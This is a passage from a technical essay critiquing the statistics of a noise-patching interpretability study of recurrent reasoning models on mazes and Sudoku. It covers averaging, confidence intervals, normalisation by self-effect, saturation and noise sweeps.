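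Suppose the sites in the three-site example lie in a line. If site 2 is the target, noise at site 2 and noise one step away on either side each have an effect of 1, so the curve of effect against distance is flat. If site 2 is the source and the target moves instead, the effect drops from 1 to 0 after one step. Whether you fix the target or the source matters when you draw a curve for one target, or when you rescale each site's effects before averaging. It doesn't matter if you average the raw effects over every pair at a given distance, because both methods then use the same pairs.

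The locality score can also be low when the curve is steep, because the curve shows the effect per site and the score adds up the effects at all sites. For example, in a maze with a path of 114 cells, the effect might be 1 at the source, 0.5 at each of the two adjacent cells and 0.02 at each of the remaining 111. On a plot, the effect would seem to vanish after one step. But the effects at those 111 cells add up to 2.22, compared with 2 for the source and its neighbours, so the locality score is only 0.47.

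### What averages hide

An average over sites can hide the ones that matter most. Suppose 104 of the 114 cells on a maze path have a locality score of .9, and the other ten, at junctions, have a score of .1. The average is .83, which looks local, even though ten junctions that affect the whole route are what you would expect if the network planned at its decision points. Miyanishi and Morimura found similar variation in one maze they examined with Jacobians, where some cells near junctions and bottlenecks were less local than the corridors. In their two illustrated rooms, some objects had 73–95% of their effect within the chosen radius and others had 3–7%.

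Averaging matrices over puzzles can combine entries that aren't comparable. All Sudokus have the same 81 cells, so an analyst can average their matrices entry by entry, but the middle cell may hold a clue in one puzzle and be blank in the next. Maze paths differ in length and shape, so the fiftieth cell of one has nothing in common with the fiftieth cell of another. For mazes, averaging by distance along the path makes more sense. Rodrigues and Kang consider activation patching hard to interpret at all for ARC-AGI, where each task has its own rule. An average over a task that recolours objects and one that moves them may not describe either task.

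### How wide should the confidence intervals be?

For the Sudoku analysis by box, row and column, Miyanishi and Morimura calculated 95% confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which draws random samples from the data with replacement and measures uncertainty by the spread of the results. They drew from the 6,480 off-diagonal entries of the averaged matrix, as if each entry were independent evidence.

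Entries that share a source aren't independent. If noise at one cell is unusually disruptive, all 80 of its effects on other cells rise together. Political scientists have the same problem with data on pairs of countries, since a change of leader in one country can affect its relations with every other. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) reports simulations in which methods that ignore this dependence "grossly understate the variability" of the estimates.

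Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, worked out the size of the error for an average over a table. Let $\sigma_A^2$ be the variance that comes from differences between sources, $\sigma_B^2$ the variance from differences between targets, and $\sigma_E^2$ the variance of single entries. For a matrix with 80 entries per source and per target, the true variance of the average and the bootstrap's estimate of it are roughly

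$$\frac{80\,\sigma_A^2 + 80\,\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_E^2}{6480} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + \sigma_E^2}{6480}$$

If sources account for 10% of the variance and targets for none, the true variance is 8.9 times the estimate, and the interval should be about three times as wide.

Miyanishi and Morimura's analysis uses shares instead of a plain average, which removes part of the problem. Every source has 8 box targets among its 80, so a source that is strong everywhere raises the box total and the overall total in proportion. But if noise at a cell has an unusually strong effect on that cell's box, the eight box entries rise together, and the bootstrap still treats them as eight independent observations.

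The averaging over puzzles may matter more. They averaged the puzzles' matrices into one before running the bootstrap, so the interval can't reflect how much the result would change with a different set of puzzles. For a single table, Owen resamples whole rows and whole columns, which gives slightly too wide intervals. If the separate matrices are available, it is better for Sudoku to resample the puzzles and keep each puzzle's matrix intact, because the 81 cells are the complete set and only the puzzles are a sample.

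## What does dividing by the self-effect hide?

It is hard to compare distance-decay curves from two channels when one channel is much stronger than the other. If noise lowers accuracy at its own cell by .30 in one channel and by .15 in another, a plot of both mostly shows that the first curve is higher. To compare how fast the curves fall, Miyanishi and Morimura divide each one by its value at distance zero, which is the self-effect. With $D(d)$ for the loss of accuracy at a cell when the noise enters $d$ steps away, the normalised curve is

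$$R(d) = \frac{D(d)}{D(0)}$$

Dividing each curve by its self-effect makes every curve start at 1. This is called diagonal normalisation because the self-effects lie on the diagonal of the impact matrix. It works well if the weaker channel is a scaled-down copy of the stronger one, because the two normalised curves then coincide. But it discards the absolute size of the effects, so an $R$ of .80 could mean that accuracy dropped by .24 or by .016.

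### A weak channel that looks global

Take two invented channels on a maze path of 115 cells:

| Steps from the source | Drop in A | Drop in B | A normalised | B normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .30 | .020 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | .12 | .018 | .40 | .90 |
| 2 | .05 | .017 | .17 | .85 |
| 3 or more | .00 | .016 | .00 | .80 |

One step from the source, A does more than six times as much damage as B. B has the larger effect only three or more steps away, where it causes fewer than two extra errors per hundred runs at any cell. A normalised plot hides these sizes, so A looks local and B looks global because B's normalised effect never falls below .80.

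B also contains a local pattern that the division conceals. Subtract .016 from each of its drops, and what remains is .004, .002, .001 and 0. Divided by .004, these become 1, .50, .25 and 0, which is close to A's curve. So B is a faint local effect on top of a flat background. If the local part has strength $s$ and shape $g(d)$, with $g(0) = 1$, and the background is $b$, then

$$R(d) = \frac{s\,g(d) + b}{s + b}$$

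As $s$ shrinks towards zero, $R$ approaches 1 at every distance, whatever the shape of the local part, so dilution makes the reach look global.

The background may be a real but weak influence on the whole path. It may also reflect unstable cells, whose answers flip after almost any disturbance. Analyzing only cells that the clean run got right can exaggerate the effect of unstable cells, because every flip then counts as damage and no flip from wrong to right can offset it.

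Medical researchers face the same problem in mediation analysis, the method that Vig and colleagues adapted for language models. They often report the "proportion mediated", the share of a treatment's effect that passes through an intermediate step. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, warns that this share can be large even when the underlying effects are too small to matter clinically.

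### When the divisor is mostly noise

The table treats the drops as exactly known, but an experimenter has to estimate them. Suppose the estimate of B's self-drop rests on 50 yes-or-no outcomes, all at cells that the clean network gets right. A drop of .02 is then a single wrong answer, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{.02 \times .98}{50}} \approx .02$$

The uncertainty is as large as the drop, so the experimenter can't tell the divisor from zero.

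If the true self-drop is .02 and the experimenter repeats the whole experiment many times, about 36% of the repeats will contain no wrong answer at the source, which leaves the normalised far effect undefined. Even if the far effect were known to be exactly .016, its normalised value would be .80 in the 37% of repeats with one wrong answer, .40 in the 19% with two, and at most .27 in the 8% with three or more. A second wrong answer therefore makes a channel that looked global look fairly local. A smooth curve doesn't rule out this error, because all its points share the same divisor and move up or down together.

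Underestimating the divisor also distorts the result more than overestimating it by the same amount. If the measured divisor is .03 instead of .02, the far value falls from .80 to .53, but if it is .01, the value rises to 1.60. When the clean network makes mistakes too, noise can correct some of them by chance, and the measured self-drop may even be negative.

Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains why this is a general problem. If the divisor follows a bell curve, it can fall arbitrarily close to zero, and the ratio has such extreme values that its mean and variance don't exist. In the worst case, where the numerator and divisor are independent and both centred on zero, the average of a thousand ratios is no more precise than a single one.

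Franz recommends the standard ways of calculating a 95% confidence interval for a ratio only if the divisor's standard error is less than a third of its mean. For a self-drop $p$ estimated from $n$ independent yes-or-no outcomes, this means

$$n > \frac{9(1-p)}{p}$$

A self-drop of .30 needs more than 21 outcomes, .10 needs more than 81, and .02 needs more than 441. Fifty outcomes are enough for channel A, but channel B needs about nine times as many. Outcomes from the same maze are not fully independent, so the real numbers are higher.

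If the data can't rule out a divisor of zero, the ratio could be arbitrarily large, so a correct interval has no upper limit. Franz recalculated a published ratio whose divisor only just differed from zero. Fieller's method, which handles such cases properly, gave an upper limit of 498, while the other methods all gave limits below 10. In another example, *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures* reports that an estimated 38.1% of the effect on a liver enzyme passed through the mediator, with an interval from −65.6% to 77.1%. Dividing the indirect effect (−0.0033) by the total effect (−0.0019) would instead have given 174%.

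When an analyst has curves for many cells, averaging the raw drops and then dividing once is safer than dividing each cell's curve by its own self-drop and then averaging the ratios, because averaging first makes the divisor less noisy. Franz's simulations show that averaging individual ratios can give biased results even when the average divisor clearly differs from zero. Leaving out the most extreme ratios reduced the scatter in these simulations but not the bias.

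Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, saw the effect of this choice when testing a circuit in GPT-2. A circuit is a small part of the network that supposedly performs a task on its own. The task here was to work out that "Mary" should follow "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". They scored the circuit by the percentage of the full network's preference for the right name that remained when only the circuit was left intact. Calculating this percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores than averaging first and then calculating the percentage, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

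Medians limit the influence of such outliers. In *Invariant Atoms* (2026), one model had a median normalised effect of .169 but a negative mean, because a few examples with tiny divisors dominated the average. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) instead divides one average by another, and checks that the divisor stays positive in all 2,000 random resamples of the data. Miyanishi and Morimura don't specify whether they divided before or after averaging, and the order could make a large difference for their weak channels.

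### Does dividing by the total avoid the problem?

The locality score divides the activation change near the source by the total change at all sites. The total can't be negative and is rarely close to zero, so the score doesn't fluctuate the way the normalised curve can. It also adds up the effects at all sites, which matters for channel B because its effect at any one cell is tiny. With the source in the middle of the path, 110 cells are at least three steps away, and a drop of .016 at each adds up to about 1.8 wrong answers per run. A's drops add up to only .64, so B does more damage in total.

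As in the earlier maze example, though, many small changes far away can pull the score down. Suppose the three sites at and beside the source have a combined activation change of 7, and each of the other 112 sites changes by .05. The score is

$$\frac{7}{7 + 112 \times .05} = \frac{7}{12.6} = .56$$

If each far site changes by .25 instead, the far total is 28 and the score falls to .20, although nothing near the source is different. The score now indicates an effect that is mostly elsewhere, rather than mostly local. Yet a change of .25 is about 1% of the length of one of HRM's vectors, and may well have no effect on the decoded answer.

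The method averages the lengths of activation changes, so opposite changes on different noise draws don't cancel, and each adds .25 to the far total. Gains in accuracy can offset losses, at least when the analysis includes cells that the clean run got wrong. A large total of small activation changes may therefore reflect either a systematic influence on distant cells or general jitter that doesn't affect the network's output.

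The locality score also discards absolute size. If every change in the example were a thousand times smaller, the score would still be .56. Miyanishi and Morimura leave out sources whose total change is exactly zero, but a source with a barely measurable total has the same weight in the average as one that disrupts the whole maze. Printing the near and far totals next to the score would help. Readers could see from totals of 7 and 28 that the far total comes from many small changes, and from totals of .007 and .028 that almost nothing happened.

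### Raw drops and the .1 threshold

To avoid misreading diluted channels, Miyanishi and Morimura plot each channel's self-drop next to the normalised curves, with a line at 0.1, below which they regard a channel as diluted. They also show the raw curves in an appendix, because diluted channels "can look misleading after diagonal normalization".

Both precautions would catch channel B. Its self-drop of .02 is far below the line, and its raw curve would lie almost flat along the bottom of the plot. A reader who has the self-drop can also recover the original .016 by multiplying .80 by .02. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses raw units for a similar reason. In one of its control experiments, the clean and damaged runs had nearly identical scores, so expressing a patch's effect as a percentage of the gap between them would have made trivial fluctuations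 look enormous.

The .1 threshold is a convention for which Miyanishi and Morimura give no derivation, and a channel at .09 hardly differs from one at .11. With few outcomes, chance can also determine which side of the threshold a channel falls on. If the true self-drop is .06, an estimate from 50 outcomes will reach .1 about 18% of the time. By Franz's rule, a measured self-drop of exactly .1 from 50 outcomes is too uncertain to divide by with the standard methods. A better test would require the self-drop to be large compared with its standard error, as well as large enough to be interesting.

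The threshold also applies to accuracy, not to the activation changes used to compute the locality scores. A channel can fail the accuracy check even when its activation changes are large and easy to measure, and its locality score may then correctly describe how the vectors moved. A more direct check of the table would use the total activation change that each source produces.

*SPACE* (2026), a paper on what a video model should keep in memory, includes an audit of this kind. Its recovery score divides by the initial distance between two predictions, which was sometimes below a millionth. The audit therefore reports the distribution of the divisor and repeats the comparison between two methods after removing cases with small divisors. The new method's advantage was .0150 without a cutoff and .0145, .0276 and .0322 with three increasingly strict cutoffs. The new method stayed ahead, but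 the size of its lead depended heavily on the cutoff. Miyanishi and Morimura could do the same by dropping the sources with the smallest total change and recalculating the locality scores.

### Damage that accuracy misses

A low self-drop doesn't prove that the noise was harmless. Rodrigues and Kang set HRM's whole H state to zero at every step on 200 mazes and scored the results in several ways:

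| Measure | Change when H is zero | Change when L is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cells that are right | −0.8 points | −0.4 points |
| Share of path cells that are right | −2.7 points | −1.4 points |
| Share of mazes with start and goal connected | −26.0 points | −7.0 points |
| Share of mazes with a valid path | −32.5 points | −8.5 points |

Without its H state, HRM finds a valid path in about a third fewer mazes than in clean runs, where it succeeds on 93.5%. The share of cells it gets right barely falls, because most of the 900 cells are walls or open floor, which the model only has to copy from the input. A single wrong cell can break a path but lowers cell accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

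Rodrigues and Kang changed the whole state, a far larger intervention than noise at one cell, so their figures don't show how much harm any patching channel does, but they do show that accuracy per cell can be a poor measure of damage in mazes. The self-drop has less of this problem when the source is on the path, because it excludes the walls and the open floor. But it is measured only at the source. Noise at a junction might leave the junction correctly marked as part of the path but send the rest of the route down the wrong corridor. That channel would have a self-drop near zero and fail the .1 check, despite its large effect on distant parts of the solution. The raw curve would show this damage, but dividing it by a self-drop near zero would make it useless.

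Heimersheim and Nanda advise against relying on all-or-nothing measures in patching experiments. They suggest using several measures, including at least one that changes gradually, such as the log of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. If the probability of the right digit in a Sudoku cell dropped from 99% to 60%, this measure would fall, but accuracy would stay the same because the right digit would still be the most probable one. For mazes, it would also be useful to measure the share of valid paths.

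### A check with a known right answer

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, used a different kind of reliability check. They studied why language models fail on maths problems that contain typos. They took problems that a model solved without typos but not with them, ran the version with typos, and replaced the activations at one layer with those from the clean version. They measured the layer's causal importance as the share of failures that this repaired.

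To decide whether to trust a model's results, Labiosa and colleagues replaced the activations at all layers at once. This "identity patch" should repair nearly every failure, because it restores everything the typos changed. They treated a model's results as confirmed if the patch repaired at least 80% of failures, and as exploratory otherwise. Phi-3.5 (100%) and Llama-3-8B (90%) met the threshold, while Qwen2.5-7B (67%), Gemma-2-9B (60%) and Mistral (at most 65%) did not.

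The 80% cutoff and the .1 threshold are both conventions, but only the identity patch has a known right answer. If restoring everything doesn't restore the behaviour, something is wrong with the procedure. A self-drop of .02, however, could mean that the noise was too weak, that the channel doesn't matter for that cell, or that the network compensated for the damage. Labiosa and colleagues also patched in random noise to measure how much recovery happens by chance. This was useful for the larger Qwen2.5-14B, which passed the identity check with 85%, but random noise also repaired 20.5% of its failures.

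Their study also shows how a reliability check can affect a conclusion. In the two models that passed and formed the main comparison, patching tended to help least in the layers that typos disturbed most, with correlations of −.88 and −.72. Gemma had a correlation of +.39, which Labiosa and colleagues set aside because Gemma had failed the check. They suggested that unreliable patching had corrupted the result. That may be right, but Mistral had failed too, and they still mentioned its correlation of −.75 as being in the expected direction. A failed check should count equally against results that fit the hypothesis and results that don't. In finite-noise patching, the reach of a channel below the .1 line is unknown, so the channel can't be classed as global or local until someone tests it with stronger noise, more runs or a more sensitive measure.

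A minimum also catches only values that are too low. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes a calculation of how much each attention head contributes to a model's activations that overshot the true amount about threefold. A lower limit alone would have passed it, so the paper also uses an upper limit. Likewise, the .1 threshold doesn't exclude a channel whose noise is so strong that the self-effect can't grow any further while the effects elsewhere are still rising.

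## How does the strength of the noise change the answer?

With very weak noise, a network's response is proportional to the noise, and the impact matrix approximates the Jacobian. With very strong noise, the effect at the source stops growing while weaker effects elsewhere keep growing, so influence seems to travel farther even though the network hasn't changed.

### Weak noise approximates the Jacobian

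Let $J$ be the block of the Jacobian that links source $v$ to target $u$. In HRM it is a table of 512 × 512 numbers, and $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which number $i$ of the target's vector changes as number $j$ of the source's vector changes. If $\sigma$ is small, the target's vector moves by about $\sigma J\epsilon$, and its squared length is

$$\|\sigma J\epsilon\|^2 = \sigma^2 \sum_i \Big(\sum_j J_{ij}\,\epsilon_j\Big)^2$$

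The entries of $\epsilon$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaged over many draws, every product of two different entries comes to 0 and every squared entry comes to 1. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\sigma J\epsilon\|^2 = \sigma^2 \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2 = \sigma^2\,\|J\|_F^2$$

where $\|J\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Miyanishi and Morimura use the same norm for the entries $K[u,v]$ of their Jacobian matrices, so one might expect weak noise to reproduce their Jacobian shares.

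It doesn't quite do so, because the patching procedure averages lengths instead of squared lengths. The difference depends on the rank of $J$, the number of independent directions in which the source can move the target. If the rank is 1, each draw moves the target along the same line by $\sigma\|J\|_F$ times a single bell-curve number. The average size of such a number, ignoring its sign, is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about .80. If the source moves the target equally strongly in many directions, the length hardly varies between draws and its average is close to $\sigma\|J\|_F$. In general,

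$$.80\,\sigma\|J\|_F \;\lesssim\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\sigma J\epsilon\| \;\le\; \sigma\|J\|_F$$

With two equally strong directions the factor is .89, with five it is .95, and with ten it is .98.

Suppose a near target and a far target have equal Frobenius norms, but the near block has rank 1 and the far block has many equally strong directions. The Jacobian norms give each target 50% of the effect, but if we measure each target by the average length of its response to noise, the near target's share is .80/1.80, or 44%, however weak the noise is. Averaging the squared lengths over draws and then taking the square root removes this discrepancy.

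Rank also affects how many draws an experiment needs. For a rank-1 block, the standard deviation of the length across draws is about 76% of its mean, so an average of ten draws is still uncertain by about 24%. With 50 equally strong directions, a single draw is uncertain by only about 10%.

Making the noise ever weaker doesn't make the measurement ever better. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, derives a bound on the error when a researcher estimates a derivative by changing an activation by a finite amount and dividing the response by the size of the change. In simplified notation, the bound is

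$$|\text{error}| \le C\sigma + \frac{\tau}{\sigma} + \nu$$

$C$ depends on how sharply the network's response curves, $\tau$ is any error in the measured difference before the division, and $\nu$ is the remaining sampling error. The first term grows with $\sigma$ while the second shrinks, so the bound is lowest at $\sigma = \sqrt{\tau/C}$. In finite-noise patching, rounding in the computer's arithmetic would contribute to $\tau$, since the experimenter subtracts two nearly identical vectors.

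The bound applies to smooth outputs, such as the entries of an activation vector, but not to the accuracy of a single cell, which jumps from right to wrong.

### How far can a rescaled state move?

Strong noise meets a geometric limit in HRM and TRM because both models hold the length of their states fixed. Wang and colleagues use an arrangement called post-norm, in which each block of the network adds its output to its input and then rescales the sum:

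$$h_{\text{new}} = \text{Norm}\big(h + F(h)\big)$$

Jolicoeur-Martineau doesn't discuss where the rescaling happens in TRM, but *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that TRM kept HRM's post-norm design. *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (2026) describes TRM's low-level vectors as lying on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of entries. With 512 entries, the radius is 22.6, as in HRM. The same network updates TRM's H state, so that state should also have this length.

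Suppose an experimenter adds noise to a vector and then rescales the result to its original length. In 512 dimensions a random vector is almost always within a few degrees of a right angle to any given vector. If the noise is $s$ times as long as the state, the distance between the clean and rescaled vectors, in units of the state's length, is therefore about

$$d(s) = \sqrt{2 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}}$$

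| Length of noise ÷ length of state | Distance moved ÷ length of state |
|---|---|
| .1 | .10 |
| .5 | .46 |
| 1 | .77 |
| 2 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.34 |
| Pure noise, no state left | 1.41 |

When the noise is a tenth as long as the state, the distance it moves the state is almost proportional to the noise's length. Noise as long as the state, which is probably what an SNR of 1 means, moves it more than half the distance it would move in the limit of pure noise. Increasing the noise from twice to ten times the state's length increases the distance by less than a third.

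The actual models, HRM and TRM, add the H and L states together before an update, and an L update also adds the puzzle, so the noise is mixed with other inputs. If the H and L vectors are equally long and at right angles, their sum is 1.41 times as long as either one. Noise as long as the H vector is then only .71 times as long as the sum, and rescaling alone would give a distance of .61 instead of .77. The attention and MLP layers can then enlarge or shrink this difference.

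The limit applies to every site, but the source reaches it first. In the post-norm formula, $F$ receives $h$ before any rescaling, so the first attention layer can pass on a disturbance that keeps growing with the noise. Take a maze path of 114 cells. Suppose that, before rescaling, noise disturbs the source by $\sigma$ times the length of its state, each of the two neighbouring cells by half as much, and each of the other 111 cells by a hundredth as much. Applying $d$ to each disturbance gives these locality scores:

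| $\sigma$ | Locality score |
|---|---|
| .1 | .64 |
| 1 | .60 |
| 10 | .26 |
| 100 | .05 |

The relative strength of the connections is the same in every row. At $\sigma = 100$, the source and its neighbours have moved about as far as they can, the distant cells have moved more than half as far, and the score is close to its baseline of .026. At $\sigma = 1$ the distortion is small, which is mildly reassuring about the SNR rule that Miyanishi and Morimura used for ARC-AGI. But the example leaves out that strong noise can also change how much the other cells attend to the source, which may make the disturbance grow faster or more slowly than the noise.

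In language models, very strong noise can have the opposite bias and make influence look more local. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* explains that most modern language models use pre-norm, $h_{\text{new}} = h + F(\text{Norm}(h))$. The noise then stays in the source's running sum at full size, while other positions receive information only from a rescaled copy of that sum. As $\sigma$ increases, the change in the source's activation grows without limit, but the changes elsewhere level off.

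### Accuracy has a floor

Loss of accuracy also has a limit, because accuracy can't fall below the level the network reaches when the noise has wiped out all useful information. If the network gets a Sudoku cell right in 95% of clean runs and picks at random among nine digits when that information is gone, accuracy can drop by at most .95 − .11 = .84.

To see what this does to a normalised curve, suppose the drop at a target is

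$$\text{drop} = .9\,\big(1 - e^{-\sigma w}\big)$$

where $w$ is the strength of the connection from the source. Let $w$ be 1 at the source itself, .5 at a nearby cell and .1 at a distant one:

| | Source | Nearby cell | Distant cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection strength $w$ | 1 | .5 | .1 |
| Drop at $\sigma = .4$ | .297 | .163 | .035 |
| Normalised | 1 | .55 | .12 |
| Drop at $\sigma = 10$ | .900 | .894 | .569 |
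| Normalised | 1 | .99 | .63 |

At $\sigma = .4$ the normalised effects are close to the true connection strengths. At $\sigma = 10$ the channel looks nearly global, although the connections haven't changed. The noise is 25 times stronger and the distant drop is 16 times larger, but the self-drop has only tripled because it has reached its limit of .9.

At $\sigma = 10$, the self-drop is within 0.00005 of its limit. No realistic number of runs could measure so small a gap, so even someone who knew the exact formula could not work back from the measured drops to $w$ in practice.

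The weaker noise in this example produces a self-drop of almost exactly 30%, the target that Miyanishi and Morimura chose for mazes and Sudoku. Under this formula, a self-drop of 30% exaggerates normalised effects by at most 22%, even for the faintest connections. At a self-drop of 60%, the exaggeration can reach 65%, and at 85% the faintest effects look about three times too large. The 30% target is therefore sensible, but it limits the exaggeration only for channels and source cells whose self-drop is close to 30%.

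This problem also affects sensitive channels more than insensitive ones. In the formula, multiplying every $w$ by 25 has the same effect as multiplying $\sigma$ by 25. If two channels have the same spatial pattern, one could therefore look local and the other global at the same noise size, just because one is more sensitive.

Saturation wouldn't matter if it shrank every effect by the same factor, because the factor would cancel in the ratio. Erramilli tested a correction for such a common factor. With larger interventions, effects estimated from derivatives explained 81.8% of the variation in the responses to new interventions. Multiplying all the estimates by one fitted number raised this to 96.0%, so most of the error in that experiment came from a common factor. In the example above, no single factor would correct the estimates, because the strongest effects shrink the most.

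### Accuracy can also hide weak influence

The exponential formula assumes that even very weak noise flips some answers. This is plausible if two digits are nearly tied in many cells. If the network is confident, weak noise may not flip any answers.

Suppose instead that the right digit leads its only rival by a score of 1, and that noise changes this lead by a bell-curve number with a standard deviation of $\sigma w$. The answer flips when the change wipes out the lead. With the same three connection strengths, the results are:

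| $\sigma$ | Self-drop | Nearby cell, normalised | Distant cell, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .16 | .14 | .00 |
| 2 | .31 | .51 | .00 |
| 10 | .46 | .91 | .34 |

Here weak noise makes the influence look *more* local than the connections are. The second row has nearly the same self-drop as the earlier example at $\sigma = .4$, but the distant cell shows no effect, compared with .12 in that example. Real cells have a mixture of large and small leads, so their curves probably fall between the two examples. Even when two models have the same self-drop, accuracy may show faint connections better in one than in the other, because one model may be more confident.

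### When stronger noise really does reach farther

A large change may trigger a response in a network that a small one doesn't. Suppose the network has chosen the left corridor at a junction cell in a maze. A slight change at that cell leaves the choice intact and affects little else, but a change large enough to reverse the choice could alter the whole route. The wider effect is then a real response to stronger noise, not the result of a ceiling.

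Ren and Liu found switches like this in HRM on Sudoku. On one puzzle, the model had two attractors (states it tends to settle into), one with the right solution and one with a wrong solution. When they started the model from many points on a plane through its state space, it consistently moved towards the closer attractor, with a clear boundary between the two regions. Noise should have little lasting effect unless it pushes the state across this boundary, in which case it could change answers all over the grid.

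Ren and Liu moved the state of the whole grid, so their experiment doesn't show that noise at one cell can cross such a boundary. If it can, noise below a certain size would have no effect on the final answers, and noise above that size would have a widespread effect. Miyanishi and Morimura read the activations within a few updates of adding the noise, which is probably too early for the model to have settled into a different solution.

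Because of such boundaries, noise can also help. Ren and Liu report that direct noise usually made HRM unstable but sometimes let it solve a puzzle it had failed before. Increasing $\sigma$ therefore doesn't always lower accuracy, especially on puzzles where the clean run is stuck on a wrong answer.

You can tell a real switch from a ceiling by looking at the distant activation change before normalizing it. In the ceiling examples, this change grows in proportion to the noise or more slowly, and the ratio rises only because the self-effect has stopped growing. If the distant change grows faster than the noise, the ceiling can't explain it, and the network has started to respond differently. It may, however, be responding to a state it would never reach in normal operation.

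### What does "noise ceiling" mean?

In the caption to their heatmaps for TRM on Sudoku, Miyanishi and Morimura describe several cross channels as "broad or noise-ceiling cases". They don't define "noise-ceiling", which could mean two things.

A heatmap could look broad because the noise is so strong that the self-effect has saturated while distant effects are still growing. In that case, weaker noise might reveal a local pattern.

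A flat normalised curve could also mean that the calibration reached its noise limit before its target. A program that searches for a 30% self-drop has to stop at some largest $\sigma$, and a channel may still be below the target at that point. The self-drop would then be too small to divide by safely, and the curve would look flat because of dilution. Weaker noise would make this worse.

According to the caption, these cases show why the reliability check is needed. This favours the second meaning, because the check has a threshold for channels that are too weak but none for channels that are too strong. However, the heatmaps show activation changes, which can saturate regardless of what happens to accuracy. The code would probably settle the question, but Miyanishi and Morimura's link to it did not open in early December 2026. The plotted self-drops provide a partial test. A value well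 above .3 would suggest saturation, and one below .3 would suggest that the calibration fell short.

Suppose strong noise scrambles the vector at a cell, but later updates restore the right digit. The self-drop stays low, so the calibration keeps raising $\sigma$ until it reaches the maximum. By then the activation changes have saturated. The normalised accuracy curve and the heatmap for that channel would both look too broad, for different reasons.

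"Noise ceiling" has a different meaning in neuroscience, where it is the best score a model of the brain can get when its predictions are compared with recordings that vary randomly from trial to trial. If half of the variation in a neuron's recorded responses is random, even a perfect model can explain only the other half. A model that reaches this ceiling has done well, but reaching the ceiling in finite-noise patching, where the experimenter adds the noise, is a reason for caution.

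### How to run a noise sweep

An experimenter can look for both problems by repeating the experiment at several noise sizes. For HRM, a reasonable set would be .05, .1, .2, .5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the state's length. Reusing the same random vectors $\epsilon$ at every size and changing only $\sigma$ means that differences between the results come from the strength of the noise and not from its direction.

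At each noise size, the experimenter records the self-drop, the raw accuracy curve, the locality score, and the raw activation change at the source, near it and far from it. It also helps to divide each activation change by $\sigma$, because this quotient stays constant while the response is proportional to the noise and falls as a site approaches its ceiling.

| What happens as the noise grows | Likely explanation |
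|---|---|
| The normalised curve is flat while the self-drop is near zero, then steepens | Dilution at weak noise |
| The influence seems to spread farther once the self-effect has levelled off | A ceiling |
| The reach stays about the same while the self-effect is clearly measurable and still growing | The reach is a stable property of the channel |
| The distant activation change grows faster than the noise | The network responds differently to large changes |

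Plotting reach against the self-effect is a better way to compare two channels than plotting it against $\sigma$, because it shows whether, for example, the H state still looks more local than the L state when noise does the same amount of damage in each. The comparison needs two plots, with accuracy curves against the self-drop and locality scores against the source's activation change, because either measure of the self-effect can saturate before the other.

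A full sweep takes many runs but is feasible for models this small. Testing eight noise sizes on all 81 cells of a Sudoku, with ten draws for each size and cell, requires 6,481 runs per puzzle for noise in one state, or 194,430 runs for 30 puzzles. Using only ten source cells per puzzle would reduce the total to 24,030, which is enough to see whether the reach changes with $\sigma$.

Miyanishi and Morimura describe no such sweep, and they base their conclusions about reach on the calibrated noise sizes. Other studies have varied the noise for different purposes. Meng and colleagues compared two strengths in GPT-2 XL and also tried other forms of noise. Uniform noise between −3 and +3 standard deviations of the token embeddings had smaller effects than their usual Gaussian noise, though still large enough for causal tracing. The uniform noise was also weaker, with a standard deviation 1.7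 times that of the embeddings, compared with 3 times for the usual noise. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer.

*Resample the Answer* (2026) tests a range of noise sizes on a model of the TRM type, but it measures puzzle-solving rather than reach. It uses an earlier method called PTRM, which adds noise at all positions before every pass, runs the model several times and keeps the answer that the model scores highest. With 25 runs per puzzle, accuracy varied by less than one percentage point between $\sigma = .1$ and $\sigma = 1$. At the noise size the study selected, a single noisy run was less accurate on average than a run without noise, but choosing the best of 25 answers concealed this.

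## Does an effect of noise show that information flowed?

Even at a sensible strength, noise shows only that changing one site's state changes another's. Miyanishi and Morimura use stronger terms when they present the method as a way to measure "information flow" and conclude that HRM's H state "writes local summaries at each token". Calling something a summary is a claim about its content, which noise patching doesn't measure.

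Suppose that noise at a junction in a maze changes the state of a cell farther along. Someone who says that information flowed between them might mean any of these:

- Changing the junction's state changes the later cell's state.
- The junction's state carries information, for example about which corridor leads to the goal.
- The network uses this information when it decides whether the later cell is on the path.

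The experiment tests only the claim about change. A state can have an effect without carrying information. If one number in the junction's vector is 3 in every maze, it carries no information about the maze, but adding noise to it can still disturb every cell that uses it. A state can also carry information that the network never uses. This might explain why Rodrigues and Kang found that removing the directions their probes relied on hurt HRM no more than removing random ones.

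### Causal effect and information transfer

*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) separates two ideas that researchers often treat as one. Information transfer is how much knowing the source helps predict the target's next state, given the target's past. Causal effect is how much intervening to change the source alters the target.

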